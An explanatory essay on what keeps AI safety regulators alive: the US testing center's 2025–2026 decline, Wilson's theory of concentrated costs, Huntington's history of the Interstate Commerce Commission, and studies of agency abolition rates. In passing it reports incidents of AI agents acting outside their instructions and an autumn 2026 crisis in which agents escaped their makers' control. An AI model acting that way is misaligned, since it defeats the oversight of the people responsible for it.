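# Political support and the survival of AI safety regulators

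## What an AI safety regulator needs in order to last

An AI safety regulator is a public body that tests, supervises or sets rules for advanced artificial intelligence. The first were set up in late 2023. Most are small, and they rely on politicians for money and often on companies for systems to test. How long such a body lasts and how much it gets done depend on who supports it, who opposes it and which side cares enough to act.

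In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) does this job. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, and the center's latest name follows that order.

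AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that by November 8, 2026, the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It also reports, citing two unnamed former officials, that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had stopped publishing reports on how leading models perform in tests, but in October it joined two security agencies in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions (NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, 2026), so AP slightly overstates the halt in publishing.

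Nobody has abolished the center, though. In late November NIST still had a web page for it, with a list of duties and a press contact, and the center still had its $10 million a year. A count of abolished agencies would therefore treat it as a survivor and miss most of the decline.

### Regulators, testing bodies and frontier developers

A regulator in the strict sense has the power to compel, whether by writing binding rules, demanding documents, imposing fines or keeping a product off the market. A testing body examines products and reports what it finds, and a company that ignores the report breaks no law. CAISSI is a testing body whose remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their systems for risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. An executive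 order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes.

AP makes a useful comparison with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles, publishes the results and sets national standards, so it is both a testing body and a regulator. The federal government can test AI models but has little else in place to regulate them.

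In the broad sense, "AI safety regulator" includes bodies with and without powers, since both need political support. But opponents have less reason to fear a body that has no powers, and its supporters have less reason to defend it.

A frontier developer is one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI as companies the US center works with. Statutes need a more exact definition, and so far legislators have mostly used computing power. California's frontier AI law of 2025 (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and puts heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Few firms train models above either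 threshold.

The bodies that matter most for the question are these:

- The US federal center (CAISSI) tests models by agreement with their developers and exists by executive decision.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British science and technology ministry, also tests by agreement, on roughly eight times the American budget by AP's figures.
- The European AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information and impose fines.
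- California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of serious safety incidents, and the state's attorney general enforces the law.
- New York is placing its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, under a law that takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois has its own state-level oversight, which like that of California and New York draws its authority from state law.

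### What an agency needs, and who can withhold it

An AI safety regulator first needs a legal basis. If a cabinet secretary sets it up by decision, a later secretary can rename, redirect or close it the same way. If it is codified, meaning written into statute, only another statute can remove it. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to codify the US center. State offices already have a basis in statute, but Congress can take it away through preemption, which displaces state law with federal law on the same matter. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal that would both codify existing federal programs and allow preemption of state AI laws.

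In the United States, Congress authorizes and funds agencies in separate steps. An authorization is a law that establishes an agency or program, defines what it may do and often names a sum that Congress may later provide. The money itself comes from an appropriation, which Congress passes for each fiscal year. Different committees write the two kinds of law. House rules let a member object to funding for a purpose that no law authorizes, but the House often waives the rule, and Congress still funds programs whose authorizations lapsed years ago. An agency can therefore operate for a long time on appropriations alone, as the US center has. It can also be authorized to receive a large sum and then get little or none of it. Writing the center into law would make it harder to close but would not by itself fund it.

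Appropriators can also protect an agency from its own administration. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has lost many people since 2025. In November 2026, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency and sought more money and protections for its staffing.

Staff are the hardest thing to replace. A department can freeze hiring or move people elsewhere, and frontier developers can outbid the government for the few people who know how to test these systems. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to transfer three of the center's senior officials, who are a large part of such a small institution.

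A regulator also needs access to the models, which the companies control. The center's scientists examine models before release because developers let them, and a developer that disliked the results could stop. AP notes that AI companies can likewise limit private evaluation firms' access and disregard their findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims for AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" seems wrong while a government body also tests unreleased models, but it is close to right for a member of the public who cannot read the government's results.

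Finally, somebody has to act on what the agency finds. A developer can fix the fault, or a department with legal powers can restrict the model. Otherwise the agency's tests only provide information. In the summer of 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Financial Express traces what looks like the same episode to a dispute involving the Pentagon rather than to anything the center found. Five Democratic senators complained of a "black-box" process and asked for a statutory framework. The government evidently can restrict frontier models, but it has no settled process for turning test results into decisions.

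### How an agency declines

Abolition clearly ends a regulator, whether a legislature repeals its law or a minister signs an order. The effect of a merger is less clear, because the agency's name disappears into a larger organization but its work may continue. The plan to move the center's senior officials would be a kind of partial merger, with the unit still in the Commerce Department but some of its leaders reporting to two White House officials. A White House official gave coordination problems with Commerce as the reason. Critics told AP they feared politicized findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, and both could turn out to be right.

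The clearest recent example of budget cuts is at the Pentagon, where the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work while the department is trying to buy them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. It then pulled its reports from public view, although the law requires it to post its annual reports online. A defense official explained that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Congress created the office by statute in the 1980s, and the statute has kept it in existence but has not protected its staff, budget or public reporting. This suggests that codifying the AI center in law may not be enough to solve its troubles.

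An empty director's post is a weaker sign. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall, the center's last director, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Someone who already runs the parent institute has limited time for the center, and an acting head can't easily make promises for next year. Still, CISA has gone without a Senate-confirmed director since the end of the Biden administration, and TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* says its acting director has bipartisan respect. The damage at CISA came from layoffs, frozen programs and the lost trust of the companies it is supposed to help.

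An agency can also keep its money and staff while its mission changes. When the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, the Commerce Department promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave the center five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging the use of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of them contains the word "safety". The center's current duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an unusual task for a safety body. But testing for dangerous capabilities has remained one of its duties throughout, so its mission has changed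 only partly.

Stopping an agency from publishing is easier than any of this, since it takes only an instruction. It matters to the agency's survival because published findings give outsiders a reason to defend it. Those outsiders are its constituency, the groups whose support protects its budget, powers and existence, and they can hardly value work they never see. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relays a report from several unnamed people that the administration told the center to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with members of Congress asking by August where the reports had gone. The halt was also selective, since the center's page shows an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, some days after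 the reported instruction.

Lastly, a regulator can lose work to another agency even as AI safety regulation gets stronger. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026 would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for review before release. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, and the NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to examine each model. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline. If the bill passed, the United States would have mandatory review of frontier models for the first time, but its AI testing center might have little to do.

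### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

The standard explanation for why a body that guards against disasters has trouble winning political support comes from the American political scientist James Q. Wilson, who set it out in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) and returned to it in *Bureaucracy* (1989). Wilson classified policies by who expects to bear their costs and who expects to benefit. A cost or benefit is concentrated when it falls on a small group whose members each have a lot at stake, and diffuse when it is spread so thinly that hardly anyone has reason to organize over it. Because costs and benefits can each be concentrated or diffuse, there are four kinds of politics.

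| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Interest-group politics: unions and employers fight over workplace rules | Entrepreneurial politics: carmakers pay for safety rules that protect everyone on the road |
| Diffuse costs | Client politics: airlines gain from limits on new competitors, and passengers pay slightly more | Majoritarian politics: most people pay into Social Security and most people draw from it |

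To illustrate the entrepreneurial case, suppose a rule costs five companies $100 million each and is worth $10 to each of 330 million people. Its benefits total $3.3 billion and its costs $500 million, a ratio of more than six to one. Each company would still have reason to spend several million dollars fighting the rule. No citizen would have reason to spend more than $10 defending it, and most would spend nothing, because they get the protection whether they help or not.

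AI safety falls in that corner of the table. A handful of developers bear visible burdens, such as engineers' time, a release delayed by a month, and the risk of an embarrassing finding. The public gets a somewhat lower probability of a catastrophe, a benefit that is diffuse and, worse, invisible. Road deaths can be counted, and a car buyer can look up a crash rating, but nobody can point to a cyberattack that didn't happen because a government tester found a flaw.

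Laws of this kind do pass, but Wilson argued that they need an entrepreneur, someone who uses a scandal or crisis to rouse people who would otherwise not get involved. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s. Afterwards, the public moves on, while the agency still deals every day with the companies, which hold the information it needs. The theory therefore predicts that support will rise around a crisis and be weak between crises, which is a problem for an agency that needs money every year.

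The autumn of 2026 only partly fits this pattern. There was a crisis, in which AI agents escaped their makers' control and an Anthropic engineer resigned in alarm. Washington responded with a voluntary pact with the companies and a new White House task force, but the testing center's budget did not change. Voters also seem less indifferent than the theory predicts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This is evidence against simple public apathy, but it is weaker than it looks because the question combines AI with data centers, which people may dislike for reasons unrelated to dangerous models. A vote in November is also an imprecise way to defend one line in a spending bill.

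The companies do not behave quite as the table suggests either. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Wilson's scheme is based on perceived costs, and a developer that expects someone to inspect it may well prefer a competent federal tester to the alternatives. An agency with few supporters will find such an offer hard to refuse, but accepting it risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the Interstate Commerce Commission had accepted this kind of support from the railroads and was suffering as a result.

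## The Interstate Commerce Commission and the railroads, 1887 to 1995

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to protect farmers and merchants from the railroads. Sixty years later, the railroads were its most dependable political supporters. In *The Marasmus of the ICC*, Huntington (1952) explained how this had happened and why he expected it to lead to the agency's end. Congress abolished the Commission in 1995, though not quite for the reasons he gave.

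### Viability and marasmus

Huntington started from the premise that any government agency faces pressures from the president, members of Congress, other agencies, interest groups and the general public. Some of these pressures help the agency and others hurt it. To survive, he argued, an agency must maintain a "net preponderance of political support over political opposition". He called an agency viable if it had enough support to keep its legal powers, extend them if necessary, fight off attempts to abolish it or put it under another agency, and get its money.

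Supporters, however, gain and lose strength for reasons unrelated to the agency. A group that could swing elections in 1890 may have much less influence by 1920. An agency can therefore do the same work, please the same people, and still grow weaker. To stay viable, it has to change which groups it relies on as their strength changes. If it doesn't, opposition gradually gains on support, and the agency suffers from what Huntington called administrative marasmus, after the medical word for a slow wasting of the body.

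On his account the Commission changed its supporters successfully once, after the First World War, and then failed to do it again.

### Farmers, shippers and presidents

In the 1880s many farming districts had only one railroad, which could charge what it liked. Several states passed laws against the worst abuses, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate traffic that crossed its borders. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission the next year, under pressure from farmers and from merchants who shipped by rail.

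The new Commission was weak. According to Hogue's history for the Congressional Research Service, *Abolishing a Federal Agency* (2024), the Commission could find a rate unreasonable but could not set a new one. If a railroad ignored its order, the Commission had to ask a federal court to enforce it, and the judges were mostly hostile. The railroads and the courts frustrated the Commission for almost two decades.

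Its supporters then won it real powers. Farmers and shippers, backed by President Theodore Roosevelt, secured the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let the Commission set maximum rates. An act of 1910 let it suspend a rate increase for up to ten months while it investigated. *The Rise of the Interstate Commerce Commission*, a 1915 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, warned that the great railroads could cause a famine by raising their charges if the law did not restrain them.

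The Commission used its powers much as its supporters wished. When the railroads made their first general request for higher rates, in 1911, it refused. Over the next few years it either refused again or granted a small part of what they asked for. Wholesale prices began to rise sharply in 1916, but the railroads got no substantial relief until March 1918. The Commission's prestige was at its peak in this period, but its refusals left the railroads with worn-out track and equipment at the end of the war.

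Some historians doubt that the railroads and the Commission were ever so opposed. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railroad executives had wanted federal regulation from the start because it promised to end price wars and override the states. If he was right, the railroads' attitude toward the Commission changed less than Huntington thought. But the rate decisions of 1911 to 1917 are hard to explain as favors to the industry.

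### How the railroads became the Commission's supporters

The old coalition broke up around 1920, partly because the Commission had stopped the worst discrimination. Shippers had fewer grievances and less reason to be politically active. Farmers lost influence as people moved to the cities. Presidents Harding and Coolidge did not share Roosevelt's desire to restrain business.

In the 1890s Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who later became attorney general, advised the railroads to accept regulation, predicting that the Commission would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". The industry came to agree with him a couple of decades later.

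The Transportation Act of 1920 also gave the Commission more reason to need the railroads. It told the Commission to set rates so that the railroads as a whole would earn a fair return on their capital. The Commission also had to rule on new lines, abandoned lines and the sale of railroad securities, and to draw up a plan for merging the companies into a few large systems. Huntington argued that work on this scale depended on the companies' cooperation, but he supported this claim with only a sentence and a reference, even though it is important to his theory.

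The railroads were useful allies of the Commission. They praised it before Congress, and a lawyer for the industry wrote a book to show how well it had done its job. They helped defeat a 1937 proposal to put it inside a cabinet department. In 1950 President Truman submitted nearly identical plans to strengthen the chairmen of six regulatory commissions, and railroad witnesses and their associates dominated the Senate hearings. The Senate rejected the plan for the Interstate Commerce Commission by 66 votes to 13. It also rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission, by a much narrower margin. Huntington recorded that second rejection in a footnote, although he wrote that the other five commissions all "succumbed". Railroad support evidently made a difference, though a slightly smaller one than he claimed.

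In return, Huntington argued, the railroads got favorable decisions. Between 1924 and 1929 freight rates were about 165% of their 1913 level, while wholesale prices had fallen back to about 140%. By 1932 wholesale prices had dropped more than 30% from their 1929 level, but freight rates never fell more than 11% during the Depression. Huntington graphed the two and labeled the gap "the price of railroad support".

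The gap closed after 1945, when inflation rose sharply. By 1950 the freight rate index was 229.5 and the price index was 231.4. Huntington counted this as favoritism too, arguing that regulated prices normally lag well behind inflation. There is some support for this, since the Commission had let rates lag badly in the First World War. But he treated both a gap and its absence as proof of favoritism, so the index can't add much support to his conclusion.

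His evidence on antitrust is stronger. Between 1935 and 1948 the Justice Department brought eleven major antitrust cases against carriers that the Commission regulated. Only one, against a group of truckers, used information that the Commission had passed on. In 1932 the major western railroads signed an agreement on settling disputes over rates. Members of the Commission knew about it for eleven years and never made the companies file it. In 1948 Congress overrode Truman's veto and gave the Commission power to exempt such arrangements from the antitrust laws, as both the Commission and the railroads had asked.

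### Trucks, barges and aircraft

All of this would have served the Commission well if railroads had remained the only form of commercial transport. By 1950 they were still the largest part of a much bigger industry, but their share was shrinking. As they lost freight to trucks and passengers to aircraft, their political influence also declined.

The Commission had a chance to win over the truckers when the Motor Carrier Act of 1935 gave it authority over them, but it started badly. Most truckers had opposed the law at first, as had the main farm organizations and most industrial shippers. The Commission had admitted in 1932 that hardly anyone wanted protection from high trucking charges. The demand for regulation came mainly from the railroads, which wanted minimum charges to stop truckers from undercutting them. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby, accepted the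 law only after officials promised a separate trucking bureau within the Commission.

What followed confirmed the truckers' fears:

- From 1937 to 1940 a trucker who wanted to cut a rate had to prove that the cut was justified. A railroad did not.
- Truckers had to set rates that covered their full costs, including overheads, while railroads could often charge just enough to cover the added cost of a shipment. Suppose that a load adds $60 to a carrier's costs and that its share of the overheads is another $40. The railroad could bid anything above $60, but the trucker had to ask $100.
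- In 1940 the southern railroads filed lower freight ratings on some 3,500 commodities to win back business from trucks. The Commission let them take effect without even suspending them for investigation.
- The Commission gradually took away most of the duties of its separate trucking units, despite the promise of 1935.

By 1951 the American Trucking Associations wanted Congress to break the Commission up.

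Barge and ship operators never accepted the Commission. They fought the Transportation Act of 1940, which put them under its authority, and lost. In 1950 the bureau in charge of them had 21 employees, about 1% of the Commission's staff, and it also had other duties. One group of barge lines complained in the mid-1930s about the rates for freight that traveled partly by river and partly by rail, and did not get a decision until July 1948. Coastal shipping fell from 235 vessels in 1939 to 78 in 1949. Huntington blamed the war, railroad competition, and the Commission, but his figures do not show how much each contributed.

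In 1938 Congress gave the regulation of air transport to a new agency, although a Senate committee and the government's own transport coordinator had recommended the Commission. The railroads tried for years, without success, to get that decision reversed, and their efforts gave the airlines another reason to resist regulation by the Commission.

The Commission's authority grew, but most of the firms newly under it had not wanted to be regulated and soon had complaints. Much of the government also disagreed with the Commission. The Agriculture Department opposed its rate increases on behalf of farmers, the price controllers opposed them because of inflation, and the Justice Department objected to its views on competition.

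### Huntington's measures of decline

Huntington wrote that the Commission's appropriations and staff were "either stationary or declining". His own footnote gives a slightly different picture:

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Average employees |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | $10,522,700 | 2,279.5 |
| 1948 | $10,743,000 | 2,268.2 |
| 1949 | $11,300,317 | 2,252.8 |
| 1950 | $11,416,700 | 2,160.0 |

The appropriation rose by about 8% over these four years, roughly in line with consumer prices, while the staff fell by about 5%. "Stationary" is a fair description of the appropriation if it refers to purchasing power. Either way, this is a mild decline over a short period.

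The Supreme Court upheld the Commission less often over time, in about 93% of cases from 1936 to 1940, 82% from 1941 to 1945 and 74% from 1946 to 1950. Huntington also cited official studies that criticized the Commission's slow, courtlike procedures and the quality of its staff.

But Huntington gave most weight to a rival office, the undersecretary of commerce for transportation, which a reorganization plan created in May 1950 to coordinate the executive branch's transport policy. He thought the Commission was itself to blame for this. The railroads wanted to preserve or restore the old order, and an agency that depended on them had no reason to plan for a new one. Presidents and Congress had therefore kept setting up temporary bodies to do the planning, but the new office looked permanent.

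He argued that if a commission depends on one narrow interest, its independence no longer protects its impartiality and only shields it from correction. He therefore proposed to end the Commission's independence, split its regulatory work among separate bodies for rail, water and road, and put all of them in the Commerce Department.

### The replies of 1953

C. Dickerman Williams, a former chief lawyer of the Commerce Department, and Charles Morgan, a senior research analyst at the Commission, criticized Huntington's argument in the *Yale Law Journal*. Morgan wrote in a personal capacity, but he was defending his employer. The journal printed a final exchange among the three in November 1953, in which Huntington's *The ICC Re-Examined* restated his case and added newer figures.

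Morgan mainly objected that nobody can call a decision a favor without looking at the reasons for it. The law required the Commission to let railroads earn enough to provide adequate service, and their costs had gone up. Refusing a rate increase they needed would not have helped the public. Huntington answered that he was describing who gained from the decisions, not judging whether they were wise.

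That defense establishes that the railroads gained, but Huntington also argued that the Commission favored them in exchange for political support. Morgan's explanation, that the Commission was carrying out the law, fits many of the same decisions. Hogue gives this explanation some support, since he describes the 1920 act as changing the Commission's job from protecting the railroads' customers to managing the industry's economics. But Congress changed the instructions again in 1940, when it called for "fair and impartial regulation of all modes of transportation", and the barge lines' experience after that is hard to explain if the Commission was simply following the law. The law and politics probably both led the Commission to favor the railroads, and Huntington probably underestimated the law's influence.

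Morgan also listed defeats for the railroads, including the Commission's refusal to let them offer special low rates for whole trainloads. Huntington had claimed that the Commission approved all the major rate agreements carriers had filed under the 1948 law. Morgan found that, of 29 decided cases, the Commission had approved only six as submitted and had attached conditions to another 16. He criticized the freight-rate index as well, because it moved when the mix of cargo changed even if no rate did. Huntington conceded that this criticism was "quite valid" but kept the index as the best available.

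Huntington and Morgan then disagreed about whether the Commission was declining at all. Huntington reported that its funding for general expenses, excluding salary increases and overtime pay, had fallen from $7.87 million in 1940 to $6.58 million in 1953. Its average employment had fallen from 2,440 to an estimated 1,634 over the same period. Morgan replied that Congress was economizing everywhere. For 1954 the Commission got a small increase, while the regulators of airlines and securities markets got less than the year before. He compared the Commission with five similar agencies over nine years and found only one year in which Congress cut its initial appropriation the furthest below the president's request. He also noted that the Commission's success rate in court had recovered to 89% and 81% in its two latest annual reports.

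I think Morgan had the better argument on this point. An agency's budget can shrink because the agency has lost political support or because every agency's budget is shrinking. Finding out which requires a comparison with similar agencies, and Huntington had not made one.

Huntington's strongest new evidence came from the railroads' own trade magazine, *Railway Age*, which blamed the Commission's troubles on a lack of resources: "No horse is able to do twice the work on half the feed." This complicates both men's arguments. It undercuts Morgan's claim that the agency was in decent health, but it also means that the railroads, the Commission's strongest supporter, could defend its independence without securing it enough funding.

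Morgan also objected to the idea of viability. If the Commission took it seriously, he wrote, it would have to bend the law to please whichever groups were strongest. Huntington replied that his analysis was "ethically neutral": an agency may need to do something to keep its support without being justified in doing it. The distinction is sound, but his article was not entirely neutral, since it ended by recommending that the Commission be abolished.

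Williams argued that Huntington's remedy of moving the work to the Commerce Department would not free it from the railroads, because the department was close to business and already promoted shipping and aviation. He cited a newspaper report that the secretary of commerce favored a bill to speed up railroad rate increases, while the Commission opposed it. Williams observed that, by Huntington's own theory, the department must now depend on the railroads more than the Commission did. Huntington did not reply to this point in the exchange.

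### What happened after 1953

The Commission did not waste away in the 1950s. Hogue gives its workforce for selected years:

| Year | Employees | Year | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 142 | 1958 | 2,260 |
| 1907 | 279 | 1968 | 1,897 |
| 1916 | 2,243 | 1978 | 2,168 |
| 1928 | 2,032 | 1983 | 1,267 |
| 1938 | 2,430 | 1988 | 711 |
| 1948 | 2,301 | 1993 | 647 |

The Commission's staff grew by more than a third in the five years after 1953, if Huntington's estimate for that year counted the same employees as later figures. His estimate may have left some out, so the recovery could be smaller. But even in 1978 the Commission had nearly as many employees as when Huntington wrote. Congress gave it new work in 1958, including a program of government-backed loans to railroads.

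Huntington allowed that the railroads might protect the Commission in the immediate future, but said that its failings must "eventually" make it unviable. The Commission lasted another 43 years, which is consistent with his forecast. But because he gave no date, the forecast doesn't deserve much credit for coming true.

The Commission also survived because it won the support of truckers, which Huntington thought it had lost. Its rules restricted trucking companies but also protected them from competition. A newcomer needed the Commission's permission to carry a given cargo on a given route, and the firms already there could object. Permits became valuable enough for trucking companies to buy and sell. Truckers also gained from the 1948 antitrust exemption, which let them set rates jointly.

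The Commission also began to protect truckers from railroad competition. FEE, a free-market publisher, describes a case from around the time of Huntington's article in which railroads asked to cut their petroleum rates in California and Oregon. The Commission agreed that the lower rates would still contribute substantially to overheads and profits, but it refused them, partly because they would hurt truckers.

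Morgan had already pointed out in 1953 that the truckers, despite their complaints, were making no serious effort to cut the Commission's powers or funding. By the late 1970s the two industries had switched positions on regulation. Many railroads wanted the freedom to set their own prices, and when Congress moved to open trucking to more competition in 1980, the American Trucking Associations and the truck drivers' union, the Teamsters, fought to keep the old rules.

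Unemployment and inflation were both high in the 1970s, and Presidents Ford and Carter both pressed for less regulation to reduce costs. A 1976 law gave the railroads more freedom over rates, and two 1980 laws removed much of the Commission's control over trucking and rail. By 1983 the Commission had over 40% fewer staff than in 1978. The concentrated interests that defended regulation had lost, which counts against the simple view that such interests always win. James Q. Wilson's theory allows for this outcome, because the two presidents acted as what he calls entrepreneurs by taking up the cause of consumers when inflation was high.

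The way the Commission shrank is also a problem for Huntington's diagnosis of marasmus, or wasting away. It shrank mainly because Congress repealed much of the regulation it administered, after economists and officials had come to doubt that this regulation was worthwhile. Huntington had wanted to move freight regulation to a better place in government, and hadn't suggested that the country might need much less of it.

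Abolition took longer still. In 1970 senators introduced a bill to abolish the Commission, and in 1971 a presidential council proposed merging it into a new agency. Both proposals failed. Even in the early 1990s the leaders of the congressional committees that wrote transport law supported the Commission, and an abolition bill was unlikely to get past them.

Its opponents, from both parties, bypassed those committees through the yearly spending bills. In the Congress of 1993 and 1994 they won a large cut in the Commission's appropriation and the promise of more cuts. The committees could still defend the Commission's legal existence, but it would soon have no money to operate. The committees and the Clinton administration therefore wrote a law to close it in an orderly way. Congress passed the law in late 1995 and gave most of the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board in the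 Department of Transportation. Twenty years later Congress made the board an independent agency, much as the Commission had been.

### Four predictions to test on other agencies

1. Support drifts from the public to the regulated firms. This fits the Commission well. When it ended the worst abuses, shippers lost their reason to pay attention, while the railroads kept theirs. But it took more than thirty years, and a change in the law helped it along.

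2. An agency depends more on the firms as its workload grows. The evidence here is thin. The Commission's staff grew almost sixteenfold between 1898 and 1916, and it was refusing the railroads' requests at the end of that period. The kind of work probably matters more than the amount: an agency can turn down a rate increase without a company's help, but it can't easily plan a whole industry that way.

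3. Newcomers to the industry become opponents of the agency. Truckers, barge lines and airlines all did. The truckers later changed sides, so the prediction needs a condition: newcomers oppose an agency while its rules favor older firms, and they may defend it once the rules protect them too.

4. A rival agency takes the work. The Commerce Department office that worried Huntington never replaced the Commission. The Department of Transportation, which Congress created in 1966, took over its safety duties and, three decades later, most of what remained. That is a slow sort of rivalry, and by the end there was much less to take.

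## How often agencies are abolished, and what predicts it

The Interstate Commerce Commission lasted 108 years, but one agency is poor evidence of how long agencies usually last. Since the 1970s, political scientists have counted how many agencies are abolished. The first count suggested that very few are, but later counts suggested that most are eventually abolished.

### Two counts with opposite results

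*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman 1976) found that of 175 organizations inside the federal executive departments in 1923, only 27, about 15%, were gone by 1973.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) uses the government's official directory to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them no longer existed. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

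Much of the difference comes from which agencies each man counted. Kaufman compared two lists made fifty years apart, so he missed the many agencies that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced 63 federal bodies created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. Nineteen lasted five years or less, so they could not have appeared on either of Kaufman's lists. The agencies on his 1923 list had also survived their early years, and many did work that any government needs. Kaufman admitted that his selection heavily favored continuity.

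Lewis and Kaufman also defined an agency's death differently. Kaufman was more willing to treat a reorganized agency as the same one. Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government eliminated it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Governments seldom stop doing a job entirely, so many of the deaths Lewis counted are mergers. The Council on Economic Policy, created in 1973, counts as dead because another White House body absorbed it a year later. In 1998 Congress abolished the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and, as Hogue notes, gave its functions to the State Department. Lewis's 59% is therefore the share of agencies that lost their separate identity, and the share whose work stopped must be much smaller.

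By Lewis's rule, the US federal center for AI testing is alive, because it has not left NIST.

### Hazard rates

Another problem with a simple percentage of agencies that ended is that it lumps together agencies that had fifty years in which to end and agencies that had two. Lewis therefore used a hazard rate, the probability that an agency will end in a given year if it still existed when the year began.

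Suppose a government creates 100 agencies on the same day. It closes four in the first year, so the hazard rate for that year is 4%. In the second year it closes six of the remaining 96, which leaves 90 and makes the hazard rate 6.25%.

Small differences in the yearly abolition rate add up over time. At a steady 4% a year, about 66 of the 100 agencies would survive ten years. About 82 would survive at 2%, and only half at 6.7%.

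Kaufman's 27 agency deaths work out to roughly 0.3% a year. Lewis's 251 deaths, over about 6,500 agency-years, work out to a little under 4% a year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

### What raises and lowers the risk

Lewis also estimated how an agency's yearly risk of ending varies with its circumstances. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) repeated this with a corrected version of his data, leaving out agencies that were meant to be temporary. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 had ended. The table shows what the paper's coefficients imply for the yearly risk, compared with an otherwise similar agency.

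| Circumstance | Lewis | Carpenter and Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | 0.5 times | 0.35 times |
| The president belongs to a different party from the one in office at its creation | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |
| One party controls both the presidency and Congress | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| The president is a Republican | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| The country is at war | 2.6 times | 2.6 times |
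| The agency has its own line in the budget | 0.9 times | 0.9 times |

The two columns cover nearly the same agencies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both studies used the variable in the last row as a rough measure of agency size, but its estimated effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These results therefore do little to support the claim, often made by political scientists, that large agencies are harder to abolish.

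The two studies in the statute row compare statutory agencies with slightly different groups. Lewis used all agencies created by executive action, while Carpenter and Lewis used those created by a president's executive order, which were the least durable. Agencies created by a department's own order were somewhat more durable, but their risk of abolition was still about twice that of statutory agencies.

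Lewis found that an agency is most likely to be abolished if it was created while one party fully controlled the government and the other party later gains full control. He puts the increase in risk at 236%, but he seems to have added percentages that should be multiplied in this type of model. Multiplying them makes the risk nearly five times as high as under a divided government with the agency's supporters still in office.

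Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to be abolished when budget deficits were large, even though politicians usually justify closing an agency as a way to save money. They argue that closure costs money at first, because it involves paying severance, moving programs elsewhere and buying off opponents. The result became weaker when they accounted for how many new agencies were being created, so it is less secure than the findings on party and legal basis.

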